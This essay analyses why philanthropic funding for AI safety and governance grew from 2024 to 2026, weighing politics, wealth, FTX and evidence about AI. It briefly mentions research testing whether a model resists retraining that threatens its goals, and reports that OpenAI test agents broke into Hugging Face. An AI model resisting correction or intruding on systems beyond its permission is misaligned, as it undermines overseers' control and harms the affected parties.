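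Rising share prices are another possible explanation. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. A 10 per cent rise in Ford's $16 billion endowment would therefore increase the minimum it must spend each year by about $80 million, almost as much as all ten members of Humanity AI together have promised per year on average. Ford could then increase its AI grants without cutting anything else, whatever it thought of the public mood.

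A shared cause would also not fully explain why foundations chose different projects. Public concern about AI could lead one foundation to pay for discussions in libraries and another to pay for tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus. Existential-risk funders chose the second kind of project largely because of arguments they had accepted before ChatGPT.

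## What happened to the money when governments lost interest in AI safety?

Funding kept growing as American politicians and summit hosts turned away from AI safety in 2024 and early 2025. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, more than doubled its main AI commitments from 2024 to 2025, and its governance team alone directed over $140 million in 2025. This growth suggests that political opportunity was not the only reason to fund governance work.

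### How political interest faded

In March 2025 Berger wrote that the previous year "saw less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". His first example was California's SB 1047, which would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after the legislature passed it. His second was the US Senate, which held a much-discussed series of AI forums in 2023 but passed no significant AI law in 2024.

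Opponents of regulation had also organised, on a scale Berger had not expected. He thought some opposition was easy to explain, since AI investments had become so valuable and the public was hearing a lot about dangers that had not yet done much harm. But he also wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. The first version of SB 1047 had provoked some thoughtful and influential people into opposing AI safety regulation in general. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded until late 2023, co-sponsored that bill. If Berger's worry is justified, a former grantee may have helped to close the policy window.

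In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and in February the Paris summit paid much less attention to safety than the two previous summits had.

Some government interest in AI safety remained in 2025. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September. Senators introduced two bills on advanced chips, experts finished drafting the EU's code of practice, and Britain kept funding its institute. A funder that simply followed governments would still have found things to support, especially in Europe and on export controls. This makes the decline in government interest a useful but imperfect test of the political explanation.

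### What the funders did

The best series of figures comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in September 2026. The table lists them alongside the amounts the technical and governance teams gave, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
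| Technical safety team | 46 | 157 | – |
| Governance and policy team | – | over 140 | – |

The figure in the first row grew by a factor of 2.1 in 2025. That is a large rise, but much smaller than the sixfold rise the public grant lists seem to show. It is also more reliable, because one organisation counted both years.

The governance figure comes from a Coefficient Giving job advertisement that the website Jobera reposted. It is near the top of the $61 million to $162 million range estimated from public grants. It also exceeds the $100 million a year that Open Philanthropy wanted its governance team to reach when it was hiring in autumn 2023.

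No comparable figure exists for governance in 2024, but Oehlsen's total may set a limit. Her description of it doesn't mention governance. However, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected AI grants of every kind from Good Ventures to come to about $1 billion in 2026, which is close to her forecast, so governance is probably included. In that case, everything except technical research received this much in 2024:

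$168 million − $46 million = $122 million

Governance received at most $122 million in 2024, so its funding grew by at least 15 per cent in 2025. The true growth was probably much higher, because some of the $122 million paid for training and other field-building. If governance got half of it, governance funding more than doubled. These estimates assume that Oehlsen's total includes governance. If it doesn't, the 2024 figure is unknown.

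Another check is to follow the same recipients from year to year. RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GovAI and the Foundation for American Innovation together received public commitments of about $19.6 million in 2023, $16.2 million in 2024 and $30.2 million in 2025. Part of the 2024 dip may come from a GovAI grant that Open Philanthropy enlarged that year but kept under its original date. Moving the extra $1.5 million from 2023 to 2024 makes the two years nearly level, at $18.1 million and $17.7 million. Four organisations are a small sample, and RAND dominates the totals for the first two years. Still, politics alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because although funding paused in 2024, it jumped in 2025 after the veto, the revocation and the Paris summit.

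The 2024 slump in McAleese's figures for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund may be mostly an artefact. That slump, coming after a spike in 2023, had seemed to be the best evidence that money followed politics. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), using totals from the fund's website, puts its giving to all causes at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. McAleese had only $19.86 million for 2024, possibly because he counted a single round. The fund's total giving rose that year, though its AI giving may still have fallen.

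The same fund shows how easily one donor can be mistaken for two. Its total rose to about $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round, and Tallinn is paying $34.1 million, about what the fund gave in all of 2025.

One small funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, did shrink. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, but Manifund found only $1.2 million of grants in the fund's public records for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed this partly to friction within their parent organisation over certain kinds of grant, including those close to policy.

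### Why technical grants grew faster

Technical grants more than tripled in 2025, rising from 27 to 45 per cent of Oehlsen's total. The rest of the total, which may include governance, rose by about 59 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million. The larger technical share does not by itself show that Open Philanthropy gave up on governance in favour of technical research.

In his March 2025 review, Berger did call progress on policy disappointing and technical research increasingly fruitful. But he attributed the growth to changes in the models. In 2016 researchers could only argue that an advanced AI system might resist being retrained. By 2024 they could put a model in a situation where retraining threatened its goals, see what it did, and test a remedy. Coefficient Giving later explained that by early 2025 technical research had enough promising approaches but was short of money and people.

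Much of the increase in technical funding was also catching up. Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants, and its search for a senior outside expert to run the programme had failed. Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024. His team then asked for proposals, with at least $40 million to spend, and simplified its approval process. The governance team had started to expand earlier and had less catching up to do, so the gap between the two growth rates is weak evidence of how much the decline in political interest held governance funding back.

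### The revival of 2026

Governments became interested in AI safety again in 2026, as AI systems began to do visible damage. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June a House committee advanced the bill to establish the American testing centre in law. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. By then Britain had promised its institute another £120 million.

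Most of this came too late to explain that year's grants. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but by May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Muehlhauser was already expecting about $1 billion, so that plan cannot have been a reaction to the break-in. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Some of that could have been a response to the break-in, because Coefficient Giving had become much quicker at making grants. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

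The same goes for Coefficient Giving's expansion in Washington. On 9 July, its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced the organization's first head of public policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a science and technology think tank that Open Philanthropy supported from its early days. He took over American AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team now focuses on other governance work and international policy. Recruiting for such a job normally takes months, so Coefficient Giving almost certainly decided to create it before the break-in.

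Watney's team began hiring in Washington that summer. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* told applicants that new grantmakers would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and asked for people who could build bipartisan support for AI governance that "survives changes in power". In the July announcement, Watney said that philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf". Kingdon placed the development of such ideas in the policy stream. A funder that thinks this way has a reason to spend while politicians are uninterested, provided it expects their interest to return.

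A shortage of staff was the main limit on spending in 2026. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars would go unspent for another year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that some groups wanted money from other donors to stay independent, that others were waiting for a review, and that extra spending could be worthwhile and still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. He also said that his team had closed its governance request for proposals because it was spending more time looking for founders to start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

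### How much did donors' wealth matter?

Good Ventures grew richer as Meta's shares recovered, but share prices alone don't seem to explain the timing of grants. Meta's share price almost tripled in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks hardly grew. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also intend to give their money away within their lifetimes, so they have to decide how fast. In March 2025 Berger called it an open question whether to advise them to spend "significantly faster" on AI risks. AI progress had raised the question, and the answer depended largely on finding enough good projects. A year later he wrote that Good Ventures was eager to speed up.

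Funding rose across many causes, which fits the wealth explanation better. In 2026 nearly every Coefficient Giving fund had a larger budget, including those for global health and farm animals. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, at least a fivefold increase, compared with about sixfold for AI. Something that mattered only to AI policy could not have produced both increases, although the two fields overlap somewhat, since one of the main fears about AI is that it will help people make pathogens.

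Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on course to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Much of that is a single gift of $1 billion to GiveWell, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. That gift and the more than $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for biosecurity or animals, so some of these commitments must fall outside the $2 billion or belong to other years. The doubling is therefore a poor measure of how fast the organisation's ordinary giving grew.

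Future wealth may matter more. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and OpenAI is expected to follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away a tenth each year, that would be around $40 billion, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. It would still be less than a tenth of all American giving, and nobody knows how much would go to AI governance.

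This expected wave was one of Oehlsen's two main reasons for spending faster. The other was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. She argued that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. The formula behind Open Philanthropy's reasoning about FTX also implies that a funder should spend early if it expects much richer funders to join it. If funding goes from $1 billion a year to $4 billion and the field's opportunities stay the same, the next dollar will do only a quarter as much good.

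The reasoning is sound if the money comes. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also expected a new donor to bring tens of billions of dollars, and FTX collapsed within the year. Coefficient Giving has more protection this time because its current grants come mostly from Good Ventures. The organisations it is helping to expand have less protection, since a research group that triples its staff in the hope of gifts from Anthropic's shareholders will struggle to pay them if the shares fall.

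In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes more generally that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The critic who wrote about the GiveWell gift made a similar complaint about the effective altruism movement, whose two largest funders now rely on the same volatile source of money.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

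A donor who owns part of an AI company and also funds research on how to regulate AI could profit from the resulting rules. A costly licence, for instance, might keep out Anthropic's smaller rivals and raise the value of its shares. Critics have made versions of this charge since 2023, when Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had grown to about $500 million by the time he moved it to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. He and Tuna have supplied most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have given away, so the stake was never a very convincing personal motive for bending policy research. The grantmakers also did not always share Anthropic's positions. Muehlhauser recommended licences for the most capable models in 2023, while Jack Clark,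 one of Anthropic's founders, opposed them.

After moving the stake, Moskovitz can no longer profit from it personally, but a charity that owns the shares still has more to give when they rise. If the $500 million estimate dates from a time when investors valued Anthropic at $180 billion, the stake would be worth $2.5 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, ignoring dilution from any new shares. That would pay for more than two years of AI grants at the 2026 rate.

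In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund, it and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in such companies and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The rule is meant to keep its AI policy funding independent of companies that policy would affect. These investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It is unclear whether the rule also covers the Anthropic shares, which Moskovitz bought himself.

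The rule is a real safeguard, but it has a weakness because Coefficient Giving is itself a large donor to the Against Malaria Foundation. If the donated shares rose in value by $50 million, it could cut its own next grant to the charity by $50 million and spend the money on AI. Nothing suggests that it plans to, but the separation is complete only if its malaria grants don't depend on how the shares perform.

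Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list or to trade on inside information. Benjamin Buchanan, who went from Georgetown's CSET to Biden's White House, responded to a related charge, that Open Philanthropy's network had captured policy. He pointed out that Trump had also used the law under which Buchanan was hired.

Future donors pose a harder problem. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and told Berger that some people saw it as the company's foundation. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said he had no personal stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI, and described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals. They are individuals, but most of them will own Anthropic shares. For example, Muehlhauser wants someone to start a credible scorecard for AI companies.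 Whoever produced it would need some courage to rank Anthropic last if they hoped for funding from its shareholders, even if no donor ever put pressure on them.

Other funders differ in how closely they are tied to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, mainly for work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, at the other extreme, owns a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes work on the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme. By November it had not published a list of them, so outsiders could not tell whether any went to OpenAI's critics.

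### Which explanations the test weakens

Political opportunity cannot have been the only cause, since governance giving reached its highest known level after the opportunity had shrunk. It could still have played a part in one of two ways. The 2025 grants could be a late result of the excitement of 2023, when Open Philanthropy decided to build a governance team that would give $100 million a year, a level the team took about two years to reach. Or the funder could have been preparing for the next policy window, as Watney's remark about ideas on the shelf suggests. Both explanations predict high spending in 2025. In a long political lull, spending would fade if it were a late response and continue if it were preparation, but the lull ended too soon to tell which was the case.

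The collapse of FTX is a poor explanation for the growth in funding. Any growth it caused should have levelled off once other funders had replaced the missing money. FTX's Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in 2022, but Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments grew by more than five times that amount between 2024 and 2025 alone.

New evidence about AI fits the growth in funding well as an explanation. Commitments kept rising as the models improved, and funding grew fastest for technical research, where better models made the most difference. Oehlsen said her own forecasts had shortened because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the extraordinary growth in AI companies' revenue, and her daily use of the technology. It is harder to judge whether new arguments also contributed, because neither of her two main reasons for urgency depends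 on a new case for why AI is dangerous.

The test cannot show whether evidence about AI or growing wealth drove the funding. The advances that persuaded Oehlsen that time was short also raised the value of AI companies, and with it the fortunes she expects to pay for the field. The two explanations could be distinguished if AI shares fell sharply while the models kept improving. Funders moved by the evidence would then try to keep spending, and those who relied on the shares would have to cut back.
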